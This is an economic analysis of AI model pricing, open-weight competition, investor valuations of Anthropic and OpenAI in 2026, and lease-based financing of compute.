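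However, developers have to keep renewing the lead. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Its price hardly ever changed in that time. Customers moved to newer models, and about four fifths of the lost share went to versions from other developers. Because OpenRouter's paid revenue grew roughly twelvefold over the same year, the median version still on sale at the end earned only 8% less in dollars than at the start. A developer whose models are going out of date can therefore have stable sales for quite a while if the whole market is growing this fast.

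Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects the frontier companies to settle into an oligopoly like today's cloud market. He thinks that open models will create more value in total but that many firms will share the revenue and margins.

### Tokens and dollars

In 2025 buyers seemed to prefer closed models even though open ones were much cheaper. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech found that closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Open models' share of tokens still stayed below 30%, according to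 a passage from the study quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that closed models have advantages that measures of intelligence don't capture.

By mid-2026 the shares had almost reversed. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models handled 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed. In July, Axios found that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight. Gordon reports that Chinese models handled 57% of US firms' tokens on OpenRouter in one week that month.

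Open models have gained a much smaller share of spending than of tokens, because their tokens are cheaper. If they handle 20% of tokens and charge 87% less for each, they receive about 3% of spending. If they handle 69.1% at a 90% discount, they receive about 18%. These figures are rough, since they apply one average discount to a very mixed set of models, but they suggest that closed developers still took most of the spending in mid-2026. Zhang and colleagues measured a gap between token share and revenue share on OpenRouter in February 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 47% of the platform's tokens, including free ones, and earned 83% of its paid revenue.

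Some of the work that open models do would not otherwise have gone to closed ones. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million output tokens in July 2026, and many jobs are worth doing at that price but not at Fable's $50. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that as some models became cheap and fast, people used them for far more tasks and ran them for longer. The cheap models drew heavy use from hobbyists and automated pipelines, while companies with critical work kept paying for expensive ones.

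OpenRouter's data probably overstates the shift for the market as a whole, because the company's customers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch between models. The data doesn't cover large companies' negotiated contracts or the apps that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves.

### The releases of July 2026

Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July. It was expensive for a Chinese model, as these prices show.

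| Model | Price per million output tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable 5 | $50 | closed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | closed |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $15 | open |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | open |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | open |

Buyers who wanted the lowest price could already use DeepSeek, which charged a seventeenth of Moonshot's price for K3. K3 mattered because its quality came close to that of the best closed models, which reduced how much extra customers would pay for them. Other hosts can't undercut Moonshot by much, though, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Big Technology notes that its size makes it expensive to run.

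The discount on open models is generally smaller near the frontier than the 90% that Demirer and colleagues found across the market. Tunguz compared prices using a blend of 90% input and 10% output tokens, which suits agents that read much more than they write. On that basis, the median open model near the frontier in July was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was 90% cheaper. The same blend makes K3 44% cheaper than Sol, at $4.20 against $7.50 per million tokens. That saving disappears if K3 uses 1.8 times as many tokens for the same task.

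The other two July releases that Big Technology described as the start of a price war were closed models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive on coding at less than half the price. Customers unwilling to keep paying Anthropic could have switched to either one even without Moonshot.

Open weights make a low price harder to reverse. A company can sell a closed model cheaply to win customers and then charge more. Zhang and colleagues found that Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 after customers had adopted it, and that DeepSeek did the same with V4 Flash in August 2026. Google's customers had to pay the higher price or change models. Other companies can host DeepSeek's model, so its customers could look for a cheaper seller of the same model. The lowest prices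 may still not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that they are below the cost of serving and that lenders are covering the difference.

Closed developers responded after July. OpenAI cut prices for developers aggressively, according to Sacra. In the week to 18 August, its GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, and Claude Opus 5 was ninth. Anthropic seems to have lowered prices in its Opus line. If K3's list price was 40% below Opus 4.8's, Opus 4.8 cost about $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. By November Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 for $4 and $20, a fifth less, which reduced K3's discount to 25%.

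### Anthropic's $600 million estimate

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to the passage of its prospectus that Nolan quotes, higher usage raised revenue, but lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million.

At the old prices, the same usage would have brought Anthropic about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion. The price cuts therefore reduced its revenue by 3.4%, while growth in usage added 52%. If prices fell by 3.4% every quarter, they would be down 13% after a year.

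The price cut reduced gross profit by the full $600 million, since serving the same usage cost the same. That is slightly more than the quarter's operating loss, so Anthropic would have roughly broken even at the old prices and the same usage.

But usage would probably not have been the same. Lower prices attract more usage, and large customers often get discounts in return for promising to buy more, so $600 million may overstate the damage. It may also understate the damage because it leaves out customers who moved routine work to Kimi, which reduced Anthropic's usage rather than its prices.

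Compute costs hurt Anthropic's margin more than price cuts did that quarter. If compute had stayed at its second-quarter share of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on it, a difference almost three times the estimated effect of the price cuts.

### Open weights, closed rivals or cheaper serving

Anthropic doesn't say why it cut prices, but competition from closed rivals is at least as plausible a cause as competition from open models. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to how its models compared with others. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. OpenAI was also competing on price. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, which covered the updated prospectus in 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*, also reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic first filed.

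The model that Zhang and colleagues use allows a rough estimate of how much of the loss open models caused. In it, a rival takes share from an existing version in proportion to the rival's own share of tokens and how fast it improves. If open and closed models improve equally fast, open models caused less than a third of the loss in 2025, when they handled under 30% of tokens, and about two thirds by mid-2026. But these estimates apply to tokens on OpenRouter. Anthropic earns most of its money from larger customers and harder work, where open models probably account for a smaller share of the loss.

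Falling costs are a third possible cause. Better chips and software make every model cheaper to serve, so prices would have fallen even if competition had stayed the same. Du argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main driver of falling prices. This is based on a Chow test, which checks whether two separate trend lines fit the data better than one. The test can show when the trend changed, but not why. Du's data on market concentration do fit the explanation, since concentration fell over three years from the equivalent of about two equal-sized competitors to about five.

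The gap between open and closed prices is a better guide to margins. Many hosts compete to sell the same open model, so its price should follow the cost of serving it. If open models were squeezing closed developers' margins, closed prices should move closer to open ones over time. In December 2025, Demirer and colleagues put the gap at 90% for models of the same intelligence. A later version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, still put it at about 90% and found that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Closed prices seem to have fallen along with open ones without getting much closer to them, as one would expect if falling costs explained most of the decline. Among the most capable models, where K3 competes, the gap is narrower, and the evidence is too recent to show whether open models are squeezing margins.

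An earlier test came in late January 2025, when DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were available at about a tenth of what established developers charged. Zhang and colleagues found that posted prices on existing models barely moved in the eight weeks from 20 January. Developers may still have responded later, since they usually change their prices when they release a new version. In the study's data, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because better or cheaper models arrived.

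Customers spent much of that saving on better models. The average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year, close to the 13% that Anthropic's estimate implies. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes Demirer and his co-authors, who also found that the median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A developer that keeps up with the frontier therefore faces a much slower fall in prices than the headline figures suggest.

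### How revenue can grow while research money shrinks

A growing company can still lose the gross profit that pays for research. Take a developer that sells 100 units at a price of 10, with a serving cost of 6 per unit. Its revenue is 1,000 and its gross profit is 400. Competition now forces the price down by 30%, to 7. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond. If it is constant at 1.5, the quantity sold becomes

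100 × 0.7^(−1.5) ≈ 171

Revenue rises by 19.5%, to 1,195. But the developer's gross profit per unit falls from 4 to 1, so its total gross profit falls to 171. If its other operating costs are 150, the money left for research falls from 250 to 21.

Cheaper serving can reverse this. If the cost per unit also falls by 30%, to 4.2, the developer makes 2.8 on each of 171 units, and gross profit rises to 478. Gross profit would return to the original 400 if the cost fell by about 22%. If the cost didn't fall, the developer would have to sell four times as many units as before to make 400, which requires an elasticity of 3.9.

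Actual estimates are far below that. Demirer and colleagues found short-run elasticities just above one and concluded that the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases total consumption of it, has limited scope. Zhang and colleagues estimate about 0.7 for the median version, and *State of AI* describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning its elasticity is below one. The next table repeats the example with these lower values, using 1.1 for "just above one".

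| Elasticity | Units sold | Revenue | Gross profit, cost stays at 6 | Gross profit, cost falls to 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | – |
| 0.7 | 128 | 899 | 128 | 359 |
| 1.1 | 148 | 1,036 | 148 | 415 |
| 1.5 | 171 | 1,195 | 171 | 478 |

The estimates seem too low for a single developer. A company that maximises short-run profit sets its gross margin at one divided by the elasticity it faces. An elasticity of 1.1 would justify a margin of 91%, and at 0.7 the company could always earn more by raising its price. The 40% margin in the example corresponds to an elasticity of 2.5. Anthropic and OpenAI had margins around 40% in 2025, so they either believed that customers were more responsive than economists have measured or were charging less to win market share.

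Demand for a developer's models rises less, though, when its rivals cut their prices too, because the developer then gains only from people using AI more, not from taking its rivals' customers. The lower rows of the table are therefore too optimistic for an industry-wide price war, unless cheaper models open up many new uses. Developers also need spare capacity to serve the additional demand, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing power.

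Its accounts for that quarter show a milder version of the pattern in the example. Revenue grew by 47%, but revenue minus all compute costs grew by only 18%, from $6.0 billion to $7.1 billion. Those costs include research as well as serving, so gross profit could have grown by more or less than that.

How much a developer gains from lower costs also depends on whether its competitors' costs fall too. Tunguz reports that OpenAI has cut its inference costs by 50%. In the example, the same cut would lower the cost per unit from 6 to 3. At a price of 7, the profit per unit would return to 4, and with an elasticity of 1.5, gross profit would rise to 683. But companies that host open models can buy better chips too. Suppose they sell at cost, and customers will pay the closed developer 1 more for its better quality. If everyone's serving cost falls from 6 to 4.2, the hosts charge 4.2 and the closed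 developer can charge only 5.2. It sells about 267 units at a profit of 1 each, for a gross profit of 267. That is more than the 171 it would make at a cost of 6, but well below the original 400. To recover fully, the developer needs savings that the hosts can't match or a larger lead in quality.

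## What investors are paying for

Anthropic raised about $200 billion from investors in 2026, six times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. The effect of lower margins on its fundraising depends on what those investors thought they were buying. They may have wanted a share in future sales of models much like today's, or a chance at transformative AI, with sales secondary. If transformative AI was the main motive, open-weight models could hold down margins for years without much effect on the supply of new equity, as the bypass hypothesis predicts.

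### The arithmetic of a small chance

Suppose an investor thinks a developer has a probability *p* of building transformative AI and keeping a good part of the proceeds. Let *V* be what that prize is worth to today's shareholders, and *B* what the ordinary business is worth if the prize never comes. The most the investor should pay for the whole company is

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*B*

With invented values of $30 trillion for *V*, $300 billion for *B* and 4% for *p*, the price comes to $1,200 billion + $288 billion, or about $1.5 trillion. About four fifths of that comes from an outcome the investor thinks has a 4% chance of happening.

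If cheap open-weight models halved the value of the ordinary business, the developer's valuation would fall by $144 billion, slightly less than 10%. If the developer was about to sell 7% of its shares, it would raise about $10 billion less. That would be a setback, but it would still raise most of the money it had planned to.

This assumes that the investor learns nothing about *p* from the company's sales. In practice sales are decent evidence, because customers try models on real work and notice when they fail. Say the investor thinks that sales would stall with a probability of 20% if the developer were on course for the prize, and 60% if it were not. When sales do stall, the chance of the prize falls to

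(0.04 × 0.2) / (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4%

and the company is worth only about $710 billion, even if the investor hasn't changed the estimate of the ordinary business at all. An investor who cares almost entirely about transformative AI can therefore react more violently to a bad quarter than one who cares about profits.

The reason for the bad quarter should matter, though. If revenue falls because rivals cut prices, but customers are using the developer's models more than ever, the developer's research may be going well. The investor might still lower *V*, since a company whose rivals can match its models within months may not keep much of the prize.

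Nobody knows what *V* is, and one can justify almost any price by choosing a value of *V* to fit. A prize expected in eight years would have to be worth about $92 trillion then to be worth $30 trillion now to an investor who wants a return of 15% a year. Governments would also have to let shareholders keep it.

### What the companies have told investors

OpenAI used to be open about asking for money on these terms. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2019 that the company had never made revenue and had no idea how it might. He said it had told investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. OpenAI also advised investors in its for-profit arm to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once such a system existed. It capped the first investors' returns at 100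 times their stake, a limit that matters only if somebody thinks a larger return is possible. OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025.

By December 2026 the message had changed. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that finance chief Sarah Friar said OpenAI invests in AI to create revenue, then uses that revenue to develop AI. Asked what worried investors most, Friar put trust first and making money from OpenAI's huge consumer audience second. The same week, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue", which favours money that arrives soon, would replace user numbers as the most important measure before the company lists its shares. OpenAI's managers evidently expect the next shareholders to look at sales.

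Anthropic's prospectus makes both kinds of appeal. It reports the company's revenue, and *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes an ambition to go well beyond chat and coding, to millions of autonomous AI collaborators on assignments that last for weeks. The prospectus also discusses AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic writes that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

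Potential shareholders had already heard the idea that AI systems might build their own successors. In June, as Anthropic prepared to list, two of its staff wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards such systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that they called for an industrywide pause.

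So a buyer of Anthropic's shares could hardly miss the prospect of transformative AI, and got few of the usual shareholder protections. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the company has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board.

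This is weaker evidence about investors' motives than it might seem, because lawyers put every conceivable risk into a prospectus and many buyers don't read it. Mowshowitz complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic believed the people with the most money to invest wanted a normal company. The two appeals also overlap a good deal, because better AI researchers would both help Anthropic sell more next year and bring transformative AI closer. Investors can therefore like the plan without deciding which they are paying for.

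### Developers with almost nothing to sell

The clearest evidence for the bypass hypothesis comes from companies that raised money without any sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025, still without any sales, it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

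Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, about three months before the company launched its first product. One investor told The Information that Murati had pitched a company with the best people in AI but declined to answer questions about it. In March 2026, AMI Labs, a start-up from Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion. Ineffable Intelligence, started by former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised about $1.1 billion in April.

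These prices can't reflect current margins, because there were none. They might, however, reflect the prospect of an acquisition rather than of transformative AI. A larger company may pay a great deal for a famous research team, which would let investors sell their stakes even if the research fails. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

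The sums are also small by the standards of the leading developers. These five rounds total about $7.1 billion, while Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, the five rounds combined would pay for a little over nine weeks of Anthropic's compute, and Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would pay for about four.

Anthropic began in much the same way. Its revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to its prospectus, yet early in 2024 investors valued it at about $18 billion, more than 400 times as much. They were clearly willing to pay for promise, but Anthropic was then raising hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars at a time. It did not raise a $65 billion round until its run-rate revenue had reached $47 billion.

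The larger sums seem to require sales partly because speculative money is limited. A venture fund can put 2% of its capital into a company that will probably fail, and many funds together can find $2 billion for Murati, but they can't find $100 billion for each of several developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already took more than 60% of all the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Axios adds that the funds' own backers have tolerated this concentration but might stop if the frontier companies' returns don't materialise, or even if they are merely good.

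A developer that needs more money than venture funds can supply has to raise it from the public stock market, sovereign funds or large companies. Public shareholders see new accounts every quarter and can sell their shares the same day. The bypass hypothesis therefore looks strongest for a new company with a small research budget and weaker for the companies that spend the most.

### Anthropic's valuation and its sales

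Anthropic went public in November 2026. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, up from a planned 825 million at $70 to $78. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the sale raised roughly $79.4 billion. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

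Anthropic's valuation closely followed its revenue across four fundraising rounds and the later flotation. The multiple is the valuation divided by run-rate revenue at about the time of the deal.

| Date | Raised ($bn) | Valuation ($bn) | Run-rate revenue ($bn) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 1.4 | 44 |
| September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 5 | 37 |
| February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
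| May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| November 2026 | 105 | 1,500 | 81 | 19 |

The first revenue figure comes from press reports and is the least certain. The May valuation is from Garfinkle (2026), *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the same multiple for that round. The last revenue figure is from Huxiu, which reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October.

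Run-rate revenue grew about 58-fold over the period, while the valuation grew 24-fold. The relationship between them was steadier than one might expect in such a volatile market. In each of the four intervals, a 1% increase in revenue went with a 0.7% to 0.9% increase in valuation.

If investors had been paying only for the prospect of transformative AI and ignoring sales, Anthropic's value need not have followed its revenue. The value could have tripled after a research result, or stayed the same while revenue tripled. The falling ratio of value to revenue doesn't imply that investors were losing faith in that prospect. A company with $1.4 billion of revenue can multiply it by ten much more easily than one with $81 billion, so even a buyer who cared only about sales would pay less per dollar of revenue as the company grew.

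Still, revenue may not have caused the increase. Anthropic's models improved enormously between March 2025 and November 2026, and better models both sell more and make transformative AI look closer. An investor who judged the company only by trying Claude before each round would also have paid more each time. Five data points from one successful company are enough to rule out the idea that price and sales are unrelated, but not enough to show whether investors were paying for revenue or for capability.

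The level of the share price also doesn't establish whether investors were betting on transformative AI. Suppose a shareholder wants a return of 12% a year for four years, and Anthropic then has an operating margin of 20%, about what it reported on an adjusted basis in the second quarter of 2026. If investors at that point will pay 25 times its operating profit, Anthropic needs annual revenue of about $470 billion, nearly six times its October run rate, which requires growth of 55% a year. That forecast is very optimistic, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. A person could therefore have bought the shares at $83 without believing in transformative AI, or with a strong belief in it and modest hopes for sales.

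Buyers were also paying for Anthropic's cash. The company had about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and the flotation added $105 billion. If the $1.5 trillion valuation includes that money, investors valued the rest of the company at about $1.26 trillion, or 16 times run-rate revenue.

Investor sentiment can change the share price much faster than sales can. On 4 December Anthropic's shares stood 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That made the company worth about $2.2 trillion, or 27 times its October run rate. Even if the run rate had risen by another $10 billion in November, the multiple would be 24, almost a third higher than at the flotation. Banks often price new shares below what investors will pay, which may explain part of the jump.

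Such changes greatly affect how much a developer can raise. People at first expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). At that valuation, the same 7% stake would have brought Anthropic about $35 billion more. A 10% cut in its prices would have cost Anthropic $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At constant volumes, such a cut would take about five years to cost as much as the lower valuation did. If open-weight models can seriously reduce a leader's research budget, they seem more likely to do so by changing investors' expectations than by reducing this quarter's gross profit.

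### DeepSeek and the investment that followed

Investors had a scare of this kind in January 2025. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model R1 was built on. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then.

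Investors sold shares in the leading chipmaker because they thought developers might need far fewer chips. That reaction is in some tension with Gavin Baker's view that lower profits on models help chipmakers, though investors soon moved closer to his view.

Money for frontier developers kept coming. Within two weeks of the sell-off, Alphabet had announced plans for about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, and Amazon for about $100 billion. Anthropic closed its $3.5 billion round at the start of March. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion, up from $157 billion the previous October.

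In the Axios article on venture capital, the writer recalls suggesting that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for funds that had gone all-in on the frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue, and the writer good-humouredly accepts some mockery for the prediction.

DeepSeek's release did little to test whether investors would keep funding the leading developers through any amount of competition from open models, because those developers' revenue kept growing. Zhang and colleagues found that posted prices hardly moved. Investors saw a threat to margins, waited a few weeks, and found that sales were fine. SoftBank had also been discussing its investment before the panic. The episode does show that private funding can continue through a fall in share prices, provided that customers keep spending.

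### Funding after the July 2026 price cuts

The July 2026 price cuts were a somewhat better test, since they did cost Anthropic revenue. Axios described Kimi K3 as the first major crack in the story venture funds had been telling their backers. The next was public support for open-weight models from Nvidia, joined by Microsoft and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

SpaceX's shares were falling at the same time. Two weeks after K3 came out, they closed 49% below their peak and 15% below their June IPO price. Axios regarded the shares as a guide to how investors might treat OpenAI and Anthropic, though the comparison is limited because SpaceX is mostly in businesses other than AI. SpaceX was also selling a cheap new model that month, so it was contributing to the price war as well as being exposed to it.

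Anthropic's flotation four months later offers a more direct comparison. Between March 2025 and May 2026, a 1% rise in its revenue went with a rise of about 0.78% in its value. Extending that relationship from the May round to a run rate of $81 billion gives a predicted valuation of

965 × (81/47)^0.78 ≈ $1,480 billion

Investors paid $1.5 trillion. On this measure, the arrival of strong, cheap open models didn't lower what they would pay per dollar of revenue.

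The match is closer than the method's precision justifies. If Anthropic's run rate in March 2025 was $1 billion, the prediction is about $1.42 trillion, and if it was $2 billion, the prediction is $1.55 trillion. A real loss of a few per cent could easily go undetected within that range. The calculation also leaves out any loss of value caused by lower sales. If Anthropic's run rate would have been $90 billion without cheap competition, the same relationship would put its value at about $1.63 trillion, and selling its 7% stake would have raised about $9 billion more.

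That would be a noticeable cost, but Anthropic raised $105 billion anyway. Open models seem to have had a modest effect at most on equity funding for a developer whose sales are growing this quickly, though investors may treat a developer whose sales stop growing quite differently.

### OpenAI's unfilled round

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). By 6 November it had secured only about $11 billion, according to Huxiu, and it gave investors more time. At the start of December it was still trying to raise the rest. Faisal reports that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that not a single wealthy client had shown interest and that existing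 shareholders had faced "lots of arm twisting".

OpenAI's sales disappointed investors twice. In September, the company told them that its annualised revenue would be about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Forlini reports that the run rate was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's own expectations.

The first of these made the deal considerably more expensive relative to revenue. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times revenue of $70 billion, almost exactly the multiple Anthropic's investors had paid in May, but 28 times revenue of $50 billion. Even after the valuation was cut to $1.25 trillion, the multiple was 25, compared with 19 when Anthropic went public a few weeks later. At that multiple, OpenAI would have been worth about $930 billion.

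These comparisons are approximate. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does, which makes OpenAI look more expensive than it is. OpenAI's annualised figure is also unusual. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that it combines income from active subscriptions with projected customer usage over a year. Investors seem to dislike this. Their complaints, reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), include the opacity of the company's accounts and how fast it uses cash.

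AI shares were also falling. The Nasdaq index lost 2.9% on 30 October, the deadline OpenAI had set, and closed 7.8% below its 6 October record. Alphabet had dropped 12% the day before. Investors worried about the industry's spending and, after the Democrats swept the midterm elections in November, about regulation. One investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". A weak market would have made it harder for any developer to raise money.

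But Anthropic sold almost ten times as much stock in the same market. Their technology was also close. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in one independent test of overall intelligence while costing 40% as much per task. Investors who wanted a stake in transformative AI had no obvious reason that autumn to prefer Anthropic so strongly. The companies differed much more in their finances. Anthropic was near break-even and added $10 billion to its run rate in October alone, while OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of sales and had stopped growing.

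This is probably the best evidence that investors watch revenue closely, even when buying into companies that promise to transform the economy. It is not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic's buyers could sell their shares the next day, while OpenAI's would have to wait for a listing in 2027. The two companies also compete for many of the same investors, so Anthropic's listing may have taken money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. An investor in both told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from it.

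The poor reception of GPT-6.2, a popular explanation for the cuts, came too late to have caused them. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, more than two weeks after it had reduced both the valuation and the target. Reports partly blame the reception for the stalled revenue, and the stall may well have made the remaining money harder to find. But when investors first hesitated, OpenAI had just increased its quarterly revenue by almost 50%, and even that growth did not persuade them to invest at that price.

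Huxiu attributes the stall mainly to Anthropic and Google, whose models are closed, so open-weight models don't seem to have caused it. Nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 for 40% of the price. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. GPT-6 Astra took 23.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter in its first weeks, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9% at the same age. The episode therefore supports the part of the starvation hypothesis that connects sales to funding, but provides little evidence about whether open models are what reduces sales.

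Some of the money that did arrive came from investors who had additional reasons to invest. Dina reports that the largest backers would probably be from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, and that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. A fund that also wants data centres in its own country may accept a higher price than a pension fund would.

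OpenAI had not visibly cut its research by early December. Its forecast of the cash it would use in 2026 had risen to $45 billion, 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, although its revenue forecast had risen by only about $5 billion. In October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This is what the bypass hypothesis would predict, at least for a while. OpenAI can afford this spending because of earlier rounds. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The $9 billion missing from the new round is about ten weeks of spending at the 2026 rate, and OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in 2027.

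OpenAI's listing, planned for 2027, will matter more. Two investors told the Financial Times that the company might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion if the mood doesn't improve soon. If it sold 7% of its shares at a valuation of $930 billion instead of the $1.4 trillion it first wanted, it would raise about $33 billion less, which is most of a year's expected cash use. With $130 billion in hand, OpenAI could still cover its 2027 spending, but it would have to decide much sooner whether to borrow more or spend less.

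## Loans, leases and long-term compute contracts

A developer can use far more computing power than it could afford to buy if it agrees to pay over several years. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies were borrowing to build and equip the data centres it had agreed to lease, and Anthropic's promise to pay rent helped them get the loans.

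### How a lease becomes a data centre

Suppose a developer needs a $10 billion data centre. It doesn't have the cash, and banks won't lend that much to a company with such a short history, so it signs a ten-year lease. A construction firm shows the lease to lenders, borrows most of the $10 billion, builds the data centre and repays the loan out of the rent. If lenders doubt that the developer will last ten years, a financially stronger company that gains from the project may promise to cover part of their losses.

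The cloud company Nebius borrowed on the reputation of its customer Meta. Nebius's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, explained in a sponsored article in The Information that Meta had committed to buy any chips in their deal that Nebius didn't sell to others. Lenders could therefore rely on Meta's finances instead of Nebius's.

The builder owes the loan, so it doesn't count as new debt in the developer's funding identity. The developer pays rent in later years, as part of the cost of serving customers or doing research. It gets more compute sooner than its sales and its own fundraising would allow, but it commits to rent that doesn't fall when sales fall.

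### One Anthropic lease, from chips to lenders

The best-documented example is a $34.5 billion deal from June 2026, the main example in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic agreed to lease racks of Google's TPU chips for five years, enough to draw more than a gigawatt of electricity. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows the money to buy the racks and owns them. The lenders include several global banks, the investment firm Blackstone, and funds managed by its competitor Apollo. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the loans.

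Broadcom profits from the deal by supplying the hardware, and it guarantees most of the debt. The lenders fall into three groups with different protection.

| Group | Lent ($bn) | Interest rate | If Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers a shortfall |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers a shortfall |
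| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | Gets what is left after A1 and A2 |

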